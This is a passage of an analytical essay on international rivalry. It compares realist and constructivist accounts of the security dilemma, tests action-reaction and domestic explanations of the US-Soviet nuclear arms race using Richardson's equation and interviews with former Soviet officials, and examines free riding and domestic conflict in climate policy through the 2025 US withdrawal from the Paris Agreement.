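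Lewis Jones also thinks states can escape rivalry, and proposes "common security", in which they seek safety with their adversaries instead of against them. Drawing on the political theorist Thomas Doyle, he argues that threatening mass killing contradicts the liberal principles that many nuclear states claim at home, so disarmament would let them live up to their self-image. This argument would be more convincing if voters seemed troubled by the contradiction, but Rendall's surveys suggest that Americans mostly set the subject aside.

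Uchaev and Kvartalnov examine how people talk about time in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that anyone who warns of human extinction is saying that humanity's time may run out, while sovereign states depend on the assumption that political life will continue indefinitely. A warning about extinction therefore challenges the state system itself, which gives governments a reason to "eternalize" the danger.

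The atomic energy talks of the 1940s illustrate the conflict. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the United Nations in June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead." He proposed an international authority with powers that no sovereign state had ever accepted. Governments that rejected it had to find some way of living with the bomb, so the belief that they could do so may have followed the failure of the talks instead of causing it. To show that the belief caused the failure, historians would need to find officials who held it before the talks broke down.

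The argument also has to account for the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that the same state system produced. One possible explanation is that the treaty asked governments to control certain chemicals and did not question their sovereignty. If so, people who warn of a danger to humanity should have more success when they propose a limited remedy, however frightening the danger is. This prediction does not depend on accepting the whole theory about time.

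### What a friend may become

The American realist Dale Copeland replied to Wendt in a 2000 essay, "The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism". According to E-International Relations, Copeland argued that Wendt had left out uncertainty, which can be enough to make two states fight even when both want only security. Copeland (2003), in *A Realist critique of the English School*, shares Jervis's worry that a friendly state may not stay friendly, and adds that growing stronger can itself make a state more aggressive. A declining state has the most to fear, because it will be weaker by the time another state turns hostile.

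Constructivism may even make this worry worse. If states' interests are always being remade, a friend can become an enemy, possibly because of a domestic upheaval that no outside government could have influenced.

Suppose a government is certain that its neighbour is friendly now, but sees a 3 percent chance each year that the neighbour will turn permanently hostile. The chance that the neighbour is still friendly after fourteen years is about 65 percent, just below the two-thirds that restraint requires in the payoff example. A government that would need fourteen years to rebuild its defences should therefore not give them up. If the annual chance is 1 percent, the chance that the neighbour is still friendly falls below two-thirds after 41 years.

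Wendt accepted in 1995 that states can never be completely certain of each other's intentions. A constructivist can still reply that the annual chance in this example needs an explanation. Britain and France were enemies for centuries, and each now has enough nuclear weapons to devastate the other. Neither can know who will govern the other in thirty years, yet they do not arm against each other. If uncertainty about the future were enough to cause rivalry, they would. Realists can answer that for most of the nuclear age both countries have had a common enemy in Moscow and American protection.

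Copeland's argument is nonetheless strong against giving up weapons that would take a long time to replace, but much weaker against a limit that a state can quickly abandon, such as a cap on missile numbers. Uncertainty about the distant future therefore cannot explain why states reject modest agreements with partners they trust today.

### Why a socially made rivalry can last

Wendt warns that states cannot simply decide to stop being rivals, even if their rivalry is socially made. A state that behaves generously in a competitive system is likely to suffer for it, so even a government that recognizes the system as socially made may have to follow its rules. Governments also have commitments to voters and allies that depend on their role as rivals, and evidence that challenges this role can feel threatening. Wendt concedes that a realist could agree that states created their rivalry and still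 think it almost impossible to undo.

In that case constructivists and realists might make the same forecast for the next ten years, but they would still recommend different policies. Wendt thinks realism can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because governments that expect rivalry act in ways that produce it. Some critics now say the same about talk of an AI race. Wendt's remedy is for one state to treat its rival as if it were already a partner, and to make concessions large enough that the rival finds it hard to stay hostile. His main example was Mikhail Gorbachev's "New Thinking".

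Wendt sets demanding conditions for changing roles. A government must face a new situation that its old role cannot handle, and it must not lose more from the change than it gains. The other side must also respond in kind, or the state that changed first will have made itself vulnerable without gaining anything. Governments are therefore most likely to avoid a rivalry before their roles become fixed, which is also when they know least about each other's intentions on the issue.

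### What would count against it

Constructivists can easily make their theory impossible to disprove by calling two states enemies when they fight and friends when they stop. Copeland makes this criticism of the English School, a group of scholars who explain cooperation by the rules and norms that states share. He thinks they measure shared norms by how much states cooperate, then use those norms to explain the cooperation. He credits American constructivists with much better work with documents. Both groups can solve the problem by using private papers to establish how leaders saw the other state before its behaviour changed.

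Wendt accepted that realists would have a stronger case if only states that look after themselves could survive a first encounter. It would then hardly matter that states learned to be selfish, because they could not have learned anything else. He suggested a systematic study of first contacts. His theory would be seriously weakened if strangers nearly always ended up as armed rivals, however peaceful their first gestures.

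Western Europe after the Cold War is a more practical test. Wendt wrote in 1992 that if states' interests were fixed, the collapse of the Soviet threat and the rise of Germany could break up the institutions that West European states had built. He thought four decades of cooperation might instead have given them a shared identity. These states did not return to military rivalry, and both NATO and the European Union expanded. This supports Wendt, but American troops stayed in Europe, so these states never had to do without American protection.

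Relations between the United States and China are harder for constructivists to explain. The two countries traded, exchanged students and joined the same institutions for decades after 1979, yet they became rivals as China grew stronger. Copeland wrote in 2002 that many American officials already worried that China would use world economic institutions to gain strength at America's expense. Constructivists can reply, perhaps correctly, that neither side ever fully treated the other as a friend. But they would need evidence from the 1990s, not from the later quarrel, that the two governments already treated each other as future enemies. If leaders on both sides privately regarded the other as a partner and changed their minds only because the balance of power shifted, realists would have the better explanation.

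## Did the superpowers' nuclear arsenals respond to each other?

According to the action-reaction explanation, distrust drove the nuclear arms race, so American and Soviet weapons programmes should mainly have been responses to each other. Under the domestic-structure explanation, each country's laboratories, armed services and factories would have produced much the same weapons whatever the other side did. The difference matters for arms control, because a country that limits its own weapons can expect its rival to do the same only if the rival is reacting to it.

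### The argument since 1967

Robert McNamara made the action-reaction explanation famous in a September 1967 speech that argued against a heavy missile defence but announced a light one. In the main passage, reprinted in Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014), he said that whatever the two governments intended, a nuclear build-up by either, or even a realistic possibility of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side." According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), this was his main reason for opposing a heavy missile defence.

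In the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara said that the United States had to plan for the worst plausible case, which meant being able to absorb a full surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. If Soviet planners were equally cautious, each side would treat the other's weapons as a possible first-strike force and buy more of its own, even if neither wanted a war.

McNamara had already made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that President Johnson could not convince Kosygin that missile defences would set off a race in offensive weapons. McNamara then described at length how he expected that race to develop.

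George Rathjens, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had served on defence advisory panels, took up the argument in "The Dynamics of the Arms Race", a 1969 article in *Scientific American*. He warned that recent American and Soviet decisions might leave both countries less secure. He thought governments could not slow the race without reducing their uncertainty about each other's intentions and capabilities.

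Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary and a supporter of arms control, gave the best-known reply. He told a congressional committee in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Many of the former American officials interviewed for *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) cited this remark.

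The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) concluded that the United States had not been the prime driver of an arms race and that other countries had not matched its restraint. The institute, a research organization in Virginia, supports modernizing American nuclear forces. Opponents of modernization often warn that it will start an arms race, so the institute has a stake in the answer. Several of the officials interviewed for the study had helped to run American nuclear policy, and would naturally dislike the suggestion that it had provoked the other side.

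Trachtenberg and colleagues make a narrower claim than Brown's remark suggests. They accept that the two sides influenced each other, but reject the idea that the United States led the race and that Moscow would have held back if Washington had. They cite an official Pentagon history from 1981, which found "complex patterns of mutual influence." That history also rejected "inexorable Soviet designs" as a general explanation, so it gives little support to the simplest version of either side's argument in this debate.

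The institute also says that American inaction sometimes led to Soviet action. If that is true, the Soviet Union was still reacting to the United States, but it was taking advantage of American restraint, as an opportunist would. A frightened state might have relaxed instead. Part of the dispute is therefore about how Moscow reacted.

### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, had already expressed the action-reaction idea mathematically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives Richardson's equation for one of two rival countries:

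dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here *x* is the country's own level of arms, *y* is its rival's, and dx/dt is the rate at which *x* changes. The term *ky* is the reaction to the rival. If *k* is 0.5, every two units of arms the rival holds push the country to add one unit a year. The term −*ax* is what Richardson called fatigue. The more arms a country already has, the more they cost and the harder it is to add to them. The constant *g*, which he called grievance, represents hostility that would make the country arm even against an unarmed rival. The rival has a matching equation, possibly with different constants.

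Suppose *k* = 0.5, *a* = 1 and *g* = 10 for both countries, and each starts with 10 units and adjusts once a year. In the first year each adds 0.5 × 10 − 10 + 10, or 5 units. The next year, with 15 units each, each adds 2.5. The additions keep halving until both countries settle at 20, where fatigue balances reaction and grievance. If neither country reacted to the other, *k* would be 0 and each would stay at 10, so reaction doubles both arsenals without either country becoming more hostile.

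| Strength of reaction (*k*) | Level at which each country settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1 or more | None; arms keep growing |

In the last case, arms grow until something outside the equation stops them, such as war or bankruptcy. Richardson did not think this was inevitable. He said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think."

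Brown's remark is also weaker evidence against reaction than it seems. In the equation, a country reacts to the whole of its rival's arsenal and not just to the latest change, so a country that is far behind will keep building while its rival cuts. Suppose the stronger side has 40 units and the weaker side has 10. With the same constants, the weaker side adds 20 units in a year. If the stronger side had first cut to 36, the weaker side would still have added 18.

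This describes the Soviet Union in the 1960s quite well, because it began the decade with a handful of intercontinental missiles and the United States soon had a thousand. It fits the 1970s less well. The weaker side in the example would stop at 30 if its rival stayed at 40, but the Soviet Union overtook the United States in land-based missiles and kept building. Moscow may have been compensating for American bombers and submarines, or for the arsenals of China, Britain and France. If not, something inside the Soviet Union must have kept the programme going.

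Richardson's *g* can stand for such internal pressure. Arms makers want orders whatever the rival does, which has the same effect on the equation as a grievance. If they raise *g* from 10 to 16 in one country, its arms level settles at 28 instead of 20, and its rival's settles at 24, although nothing has changed in the rival's own politics. Domestic interests can thus start a build-up that spreads to the other side as the rival reacts.

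### Why most statistical tests found little reaction

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending on both sides grew at an accelerating rate, which he took as support for the model. But Smith points out that the same growth could come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, or from both sides responding to a third. *Deterrence and the Arms Race* (Kugler, Organski and Fox, 1980) cites a later study showing that a purely domestic model fits Richardson's figures just as well. In that model, officials start from last year's budget and add a little as agencies bargain for more.

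In *Arms Races* (1980), Saris and Middendorp observed that Richardson's model and its best-known successors all assumed an action-reaction process between two nations. A model's good fit to the data therefore could not show that the assumption was right. To check it, researchers had to compare reaction and domestic pressure as explanations in the same test.

Most statistical studies found that domestic forces, rather than reactions to each other, overwhelmingly drove both superpowers' arms acquisitions, Aboughoushe reports in a 1992 doctoral thesis, *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*. Smith likewise finds only limited evidence that a stable Richardson-type equation describes countries' military spending. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became openly nuclear powers.

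These results are surprising, because American planners said openly that they were responding to Soviet forces. The tests may have missed a real reaction, and one likely reason is that most used total military spending. Suppose the United States responds to a Soviet missile defence by adding 300 warheads to its missiles, and in the same year retires 300 bombs along with some old bombers. The total has not changed, so a test that uses totals will find no response.

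Lead times cause a similar problem. A government may take years to detect a new weapon, design an answer and build it. Kugler and colleagues allowed for delays of up to five years, which they considered generous, but a complicated weapon could take longer. Delays will also differ between weapons, so the yearly figures mix their effects together.

These tests also unfairly favor the domestic model. Last year's budget is nearly always the best predictor of this year's, which can look like bureaucratic habit even when the spending began as a response to a rival. A government that orders a missile in response to its rival will pay for it over many years, and after the first year the test counts most of that spending as an effect of the previous budget.

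Soviet secrecy added further errors, because outsiders could not see the military budget and American analysts instead estimated what Soviet weapons would have cost to produce in the United States. Kugler and colleagues reply that American leaders based their decisions on these same distorted figures. This is a good defence for studying whether Washington reacted to Moscow, but it does not help much with the Soviet side of the race.

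Governments also react to forecasts. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), McNamara wrote that the Soviet Union was installing protected missiles faster than the previous year's intelligence estimate had predicted. But the American programme already allowed for this, because officials had based it on a "higher than expected" Soviet force. An American response to a forecast can therefore appear in the data before the Soviet weapons do, or without a matching Soviet buildup if the forecast was wrong, as in the missile gap.

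Aboughoushe tried to avoid some of these problems by treating the arms race as several smaller races over particular weapons. For each kind of weapon, he tested a new model against the number of warheads each side deployed in the years when that weapon mattered most. The table compares his results with two earlier tests, by Charles Ostrom and John Lambelet, which Kugler and colleagues describe.

| Test | What it measured | Evidence of reaction |
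|---|---|---|
| Ostrom | Total American and Soviet defence spending, 1954–75 | The reaction and domestic models both did about as well as a random one |
| Lambelet | Strategic weapons | Yes, strongest over two years; he did not test the domestic model |
| Aboughoushe | Warheads on land-based missiles, 1960–71 | Strong, but the two sides responded differently |
| Aboughoushe | Warheads on submarines, 1972–87 | Yes |
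| Aboughoushe | All strategic warheads, 1967–84 | None |

The contrast between the last row and the two above it suggests that totals can hide a reaction, but it is not conclusive, because Aboughoushe had only 12 yearly figures for land-based missiles and 16 for submarines. In *Econometrics and Arms Races*, Rattinger (1976) had complained that researchers often applied "almost ridiculously oversimplified models to short series of unreliable data." He noted that with six observations and four explanatory variables, a model must account for more than 99 percent of the variation before the result means anything. Smith adds that a researcher who can choose the weapons, the years and the form of the equation can keep searching until the results confirm what he already believed.

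The lack of a visible reaction in spending totals is therefore weak evidence that the superpowers did not respond to each other. Researchers can learn more from the history of a single weapon, because they can check what officials knew and what reasons they gave at each stage.

### The multiple-warhead missile

The MIRV, a set of warheads that one missile carries to separate targets, was partly an answer to missile defence. A defender with 100 interceptors that each destroy one warhead could in theory stop 100 single-warhead missiles. If each missile carries three warheads instead, 200 warheads get through without the attacker adding a missile.

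According to a U.S. Department of Defense memorandum, the Soviet Union had begun to deploy missile defences around Moscow by the end of 1966 and might also be deploying a second system elsewhere. This was the Tallinn system, which the Joint Chiefs cited as proof of hostile intent. McNamara preferred to respond with an offensive force that could get through any Soviet defence, and MIRVs were a cheap way to provide one.

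Soviet missile defence was only one reason for multiple warheads. American engineers had started work on them before anyone knew how large that defence would be, and the Air Force liked a weapon that could cover more Soviet targets without more missiles. These mixed motives help explain why Kurth found both strategic and bureaucratic explanations of the MIRV plausible.

The United States put its first MIRVs into service in 1970. The 1972 treaty on missile defence limited each country to two sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. According to the McNamara speech, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines in 1967. If each of the 200 interceptors allowed to the Soviet Union had destroyed a missile, more than 1,400 missiles would still have got through, even with only one warhead each. A Soviet first strike would have reduced that number,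 but most of the submarines were at sea at any given time.

The original reason for MIRVs had largely disappeared, but the United States kept deploying them. Officials could defend this as insurance in case the treaty collapsed, and they also had a new argument based on the 1972 agreements. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* explains that these agreements froze the number of offensive missiles for five years while the Soviet Union was ahead. The United States made up for this with its lead in warheads, which it held because only it had MIRVs at the time.

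The domestic-structure explanation predicts that weapons will outlive their first justification, as had already happened with American missile defence in 1969. But this weapon's new justification was also about Soviet forces, and the Soviet Union did lead in missiles. By Fearon's test, a unified American state might well have kept a weapon in which it had a clear advantage.

Such a state might also have foreseen that the advantage would not last, since Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads. Both governments proposed limits on MIRVs in 1970, but on terms the other was unlikely to accept. The American proposal required on-site inspection, which Moscow had long resisted. The Soviet proposal would have banned deployment but allowed testing, so Soviet engineers could have caught up. The fear of being exploited that Jervis describes seems to have prevented agreement,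 though each side may also have made its offer knowing that the other would refuse.

The Soviet response is easier to interpret. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a 1995 doctoral thesis based on interviews with former Soviet officials, John Hines reports that the Soviet Union quickly developed its own MIRVs in the early 1970s in response to the American ones. The Soviet warheads were behind the "window of vulnerability", although Podvig showed that they were less accurate than Americans feared. The United States had built MIRVs partly to get through Soviet defences, and the Soviet MIRVs then became a reason for it to build more missiles.

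The two countries did not match each other's restraint as readily. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon and White House official, told Trachtenberg and colleagues that when the United States reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each, Russia did not follow. This is a fair objection to the idea that one side's restraint will lead to the other's, but Russia depends more on land-based missiles than the United States does, so it had more to lose by doing the same.

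### What Soviet officials remembered

Hines was an American defence analyst who had grown frustrated with colleagues who were certain of Soviet intentions despite ambiguous evidence. From 1990 he interviewed more than twenty former Soviet officers, military analysts and managers of the arms industry. BDM, a Pentagon contractor, used the interviews in a two-volume study completed in 1995. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) made the study public with their summary, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

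The interviewees said that Soviet industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces asked for, and built some that they did not want. Western analysts had generally assumed that the armed forces decided what they needed and that industry supplied it. Design bureaus competed to produce missiles for the same missions in what the study called an "internal arms race". When someone proposed cutting the number of missiles, industry officials objected that it would cause unemployment. This resembles the "follow-on imperative" that Kurth found in American contracts, although the Soviet factories belonged to the state rather than to shareholders.

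Hines traces industry's power partly to Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982. Nikita Khrushchev had often cancelled weapons early in their development, but Brezhnev, who had risen through the defence industry, avoided decisions that would favour one group over another, so rival programmes all went ahead. One general who had worked on missile procurement recalled that the Soviet Union was developing 12 intercontinental missiles at once. In 1976 Dmitrii Ustinov, the most powerful figure in the arms industry, became defence minister. Another general said this meant that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy."

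Yet the same people said they had feared the United States. According to Burr and Savranskaya, virtually all the Soviet interviewees believed it was preparing for a first strike. Their reasons included the accuracy of American warheads and the American refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Satellite photographs showed that American missile silos had rather weak covers and stood close together. Soviet commanders concluded that such missiles could not survive an attack, so the Americans must intend to fire them first.

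Missile silos are a good example of the security dilemma, because a silo that its owner thought was adequately protected looked to the other side like preparation for an attack. The fear had some basis, since American war plans included an option to strike first if there was clear warning of an imminent Soviet attack, and Soviet commanders wanted the same option. Ideology made the fear worse, since Soviet doctrine held that the capitalist powers were aggressive by nature.

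The political leaders seem to have been frightened too. In a 1972 exercise, officers told the Kremlin that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button, and that he asked the defence minister whether it was definitely only an exercise.

The officials whom Hines interviewed did not think that equal nuclear forces would have made them safe, since a technical advance could quickly upset the balance. They believed that the only stable arrangement was for one side to be clearly ahead, and they wanted to be that side. If American leaders had felt the same way, the two countries would have faced a deep security dilemma, because both could not be ahead at once.

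Fear and industrial interest can both drive an arms build-up, since factories with spare capacity will offer several new missiles and frightened leaders are less likely to refuse them. Hines found that the Soviet Union mostly developed technology in reaction to American technology or in imitation of it, while the needs of industry determined how many weapons it built. The reaction could be mistaken, as when the Soviet Union built its own space shuttle, over the Defence Ministry's objections, because it wrongly believed that the American shuttle was a military system.

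Andrew Marshall, who headed the Pentagon office that had commissioned the BDM study, expressed some dissatisfaction with it in a covering memorandum of September 1995. Burr and Savranskaya note that he was not persuaded that industry had determined the size of Soviet forces.

Some of Hines's own evidence supports Marshall's doubt. Several interviewees said that Andrei Grechko, a career soldier who was defence minister from 1967 to 1976, preferred large numbers of missiles to more accurate or better protected ones, and overruled advisers who disagreed. The large Soviet build-up therefore had a powerful military supporter until at least 1976.

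The interviewees' accounts may also be unreliable. They were recalling events from up to 30 years earlier, while the Soviet state was collapsing or after it had collapsed. Officers had a reason to blame industry for waste, and almost everyone had a reason to describe Soviet policy as defensive. Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on the defence industry, insisted that the American MX missile had alarmed Moscow in the mid-1960s. When Hines objected that the programme began in the 1970s, Kataev replied that Soviet intelligence had reported the name as early as 1963.

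Hines knew about these problems and, where possible, put the same questions to everyone, interviewed people separately and compared their answers with a restricted Soviet military journal and lectures from the General Staff's academy. He could not check the answers against the most important records, because Soviet archives for the years after 1963 remained almost entirely closed to him. His finding that industry usually won its disputes with the military is among the more reliable, since people from both sides agreed on it. Podvig later reached a similar view of industry's role using Kataev's papers, but this support is only partly independent, because Kataev was one of Hines's main sources.

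### Timing, size and variety

Hines's distinction suggests that, more generally, outside threats may explain why and when the superpowers started major programmes, while domestic interests explain how many weapons they built and how many kinds.

The strongest evidence for this is the variety of Soviet missiles. A frightened but unified Soviet state would have had some reason to develop competing missiles, in case one design failed. It is hard to see why it would have needed 12 designs at once, especially when several had the same mission. It could have spent the money on building more of the best missiles or on protecting them.

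The idea that each arsenal responded to the other fits the timing of Soviet weapons better than that of American ones. Soviet MIRVs followed American MIRVs within a few years, consistent with Evangelista's finding that Soviet innovation was largely a response to American innovation. He found that new American weapons usually began in the laboratories, so a foreign threat helps explain when they were funded but not where they originated.

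The size of the arsenals is the most doubtful part of the argument, because fear alone can produce a very large arsenal. In a private conversation about strategic weapons in December 1962, reproduced by Arms Control Wonk, McNamara advised President Kennedy to buy "twice what any reasonable person would say is required". He did not believe the country could risk having too few.

Not every unnecessary weapon is evidence of domestic interests, since McNamara was not trying to win votes or protect a factory. But the doubling was not a response to any particular Soviet weapon either. Five years later, McNamara said that the American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The margin was large even after allowing for weapons lost in a surprise attack. By then he was also struggling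 to limit what the armed services said they needed, so both fear and service interests kept the arsenal large.

Americans could count the surplus Soviet missiles but could not see the bargaining that had produced them. Hines thinks this led analysts to exaggerate Soviet aggressiveness. He also believes that the size of Soviet forces depended very little on what the United States did.

If both points are right, it was mainly the United States that reacted to the other side's numbers. In Richardson's equation, suppose the Soviet Union does not react at all and its industry raises its *g* to 16, while the United States keeps *k* = 0.5 and *g* = 10. Soviet arms settle at 16 and American arms at 18. If American hostility then eases and American *g* falls to 4, American arms fall to 12 but Soviet arms stay at 16. If American *g* instead stays at 10 and the Soviet leadership restrains its factories,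 bringing Soviet *g* down to 10, Soviet arms fall to 10 and American arms to 15.

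## Climate policy: failure without an arms race

Fear and domestic interests are hard to separate as causes of the nuclear arms race because both produce more missiles. In climate policy, military distrust plays only a small part. A government does not expect a neighbour to invade because it closes its coal plants, and outsiders can estimate most of a country's carbon emissions from the fuel it burns. Action has still fallen far short. Even if governments kept all their current pledges, global emissions would fall by 11–15 percent between 2025 and 2035, according to the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment, summarized in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Keeping the overshoot of the 1.5°C warming limit as small as possible would take a cut of 45 percent.

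### Free riding

The usual explanation for weak climate policy is free riding, which means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. A country pays the whole cost of cutting its own emissions but receives only a small part of the benefit, because a steadier climate helps every country whether or not it contributed.

Suppose ten similar countries can each make a cut that costs 30 and brings benefits of 100, which the ten share equally. For any one of them, the results are:

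| | The other nine cut | The other nine do not |
|---|---|---|
| We cut | 70 | −20 |
| We do not cut | 90 | 0 |

Suppose ten countries are each deciding whether to cut emissions, and each is 20 units better off not cutting, whatever the others do. None of them cuts, so each ends up with 0, although each would have had 70 if all had cut. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which no country wants to conquer another.

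A free rider doesn't want to pay for other countries' benefit, whereas a government in a security dilemma fears that others will attack or dominate it. Trust therefore helps only with the security dilemma. In the earlier arms example, a government that was sure its rival would hold back had good reason to hold back too, but here a government that is sure the other nine will cut still gains by not cutting. Inspectors could show who had failed to cut, but this would change nothing unless the country then lost more than 20 for failing.

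Such penalties are hard to arrange. A country can respond to a trading partner's tariff increase by raising tariffs on that partner alone, but if it raises its emissions to punish a free rider, it harms everybody, including itself. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, asked whether governments could solve this problem by linking climate cooperation to trade. They concluded that linkage is at best a coordination game, in which a country benefits from going along only if enough others do.

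### Do governments wait for one another?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) used statistics, archives and interviews to test whether governments behave like free riders. They reasoned that free-riding governments would make their policies depend on what others do, and would do little until a treaty restrained free riders. They found weak evidence for both patterns. They argued that climate policy can be explained by fights within each country between the groups that would gain from it and the groups that would lose.

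The first carbon taxes fit their argument. Finland introduced one in 1990, and Sweden and Norway followed in 1991, before any climate treaty existed. Small countries receive a tiny share of the benefit from their own cuts, so if free riding explained climate policy, they should have acted last. But Sweden soon gave its industry a lower rate, partly because foreign competitors paid no such tax. Other countries' policies thus affected the design of the Swedish tax but did not prevent it.

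Evidence from public opinion is also mixed. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found that few wanted their country's cuts in fossil fuel use to depend on whether other countries made cuts too. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve, however, found in survey experiments that people support a climate agreement more when more countries take part. These findings are compatible, because someone can want their own country to act regardless of what others do and still prefer a treaty that spreads the cost.

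Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, raised the more basic objection that standard models of collective action imply neither of the two patterns. If so, failing to find the patterns is not evidence for or against free riding.

Suppose two countries can cut emissions, and each unit cut costs 4 to the country that makes it. The early cuts prevent the worst damage, so once the two have cut *A* units in total, a small further cut is worth 10 − *A* per unit to each. A country acting for itself will cut until the total reaches 6, because beyond that a further unit is worth less than 4 to it. If one country cuts 2, the other will cut 4, and if one cuts 4, the other will cut only 2. The best total for both together is 8, where the last unit is worth 2 to each and their combined benefit equals the cost of 4.

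Both countries in this example free ride, since they stop at 6 instead of 8. Yet they act without a treaty, and neither matches the other's efforts. Swedish carbon taxes are therefore consistent with the theory, provided that Sweden expected enough benefit from them.

The theory is still open to challenge, because the example implies that a country will cut emissions less when others cut more.

 

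Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied to the objection in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* and, as the title indicates, held to their position. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tested the free-riding prediction directly and found the opposite. When the average strictness of other countries' climate policies rose by one point on either of two standard indexes, a country's own policies were 0.8 to 1.0 points stricter the following year.

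Melnick presents this result as a correlation, and it doesn't prove that countries respond to one another. Cheaper solar panels could have led them all to tighten their policies at about the same time. He allowed for a steady upward trend in each country, but panel prices did not fall steadily.

He also compared the number of climate laws that other countries passed before and after two American elections. If countries make up for each other's inaction, they should have passed more laws after Donald Trump won in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden won in 2020. Trump's victory had no statistically significant effect, and other countries passed more laws after Biden's. The 2020 comparison spans several years that included the pandemic and a major climate conference, so Biden's election may not be the only cause of the increase. Laws also differ greatly in how much they cut emissions.

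Melnick argues that governments learn from each other whether green investment pays. One country's climate policy reduces the need for another's but also suggests that such policies are good for the economy, and the second effect can outweigh the first. Free riding may therefore occur without being the main influence on what governments do.

### Owners of coal mines and coastal property

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale 2021) explains domestic fights over climate policy by what people own. Oil fields, coal plants and cattle farms lose value if governments cut emissions, while coastal property, fisheries and farms in dry areas lose value if governments don't. Assets here include workers' skills, since a coal miner may struggle to find equally well-paid work in the solar industry.

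The losses can be total, which makes compromise harder. Bełchatów, a Polish city of about 60,000 people, has a coal mine and power plants that employ 8,000 of them and generate a fifth of the country's electricity. A treaty that required every other country to close its coal plants too would do little to reduce the city's losses.

International agreements can win over a steelmaker, whose main worry is foreign competitors with cheaper energy, but a coal town needs compensation or new work. The free-riding and domestic-conflict explanations are thus partly compatible, because some domestic groups care a great deal about what other countries do.

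Colgan and his co-authors add that the balance of power changes over time. Valuable assets bring political influence, so a policy that reduces the value of coal plants also weakens the people who would repeal it, while a policy that protects coal keeps the industry's defenders strong. Early decisions can therefore have lasting effects in either direction.

Saudi Arabia is their best evidence against the free-riding explanation. A free rider should welcome other countries' emissions cuts, but the Saudi government has worked to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5°C limit, because cuts anywhere reduce demand for its oil. This obstruction doesn't clearly support a domestic explanation either, since by Fearon's test a unified Saudi state might well do the same to protect its main export.

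Subsidies for fossil fuel production are better evidence for the domestic explanation. A free rider saves money by leaving emissions cuts to others, while governments that subsidize production spend public money in ways that increase emissions. Some may want a secure energy supply, but where cheaper alternatives exist, pressure from concentrated interests is a more likely reason.

The other half of the theory is less certain. Colgan and his co-authors expect owners of threatened property to become a political force, and point out that investors holding $22 trillion in assets urged governments in 2017 to keep supporting the Paris Agreement. The Netherlands gives some reason for doubt, since its courts had to order the government to cut emissions faster even though much of the country lies below sea level. People may not know their property is at risk, or may prefer to spend money on sea walls,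 which protect them whatever other countries do.

### The second American withdrawal from Paris

Trump's second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which he ordered in January 2025, offers another test. The explanations predict different responses from other countries:

| Explanation | What other countries should do |
|---|---|
| Free riding, as in the two-country example | Cut more, to make up part of the difference |
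| Matching what others do | Cut less |
| Learning from others | Cut less, if they take the withdrawal as a sign that green policies don't pay |
| Domestic conflict | Change little, unless power shifts at home |

People who worry about free riding often expect countries to match one another's efforts. Resources, the magazine of the research organization Resources for the Future, warned that a long American absence could make other countries less willing to adopt ambitious policies. The simple model of free riding predicts the opposite.

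Other countries did not rush to leave after Trump's announcement. Melanie Pill of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the European Union, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Japan stood by the agreement. An Indonesian envoy questioned the agreement's relevance, but his ministry then backed it. Argentina's president had considered leaving even before Trump's decision, but doing so might have breached a trade deal with the European Union. Argentina therefore had a foreign reason to stay that depended on trade, as Barrett and Dannenberg's work would suggest.

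Other countries did little to fill the gap. In July 2025 China and the European Union promised to strengthen their targets, and Asia Times reports that their statement alluded to American policy. But by the end of September only 60 parties to the agreement had submitted or announced pledges for 2035, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* concluded that the new pledges had barely changed the forecast for warming. Russia and Turkey submitted pledges that looked weaker than their existing policies, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming*. Russia's oil and gas exports would explain its pledge. That explanation fits Turkey less well because it imports most of its oil and gas, though it does mine coal.

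American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as demand for electricity grew and coal power recovered. According to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), every other major economy in the top 20 either reduced its emissions or slowed their growth.

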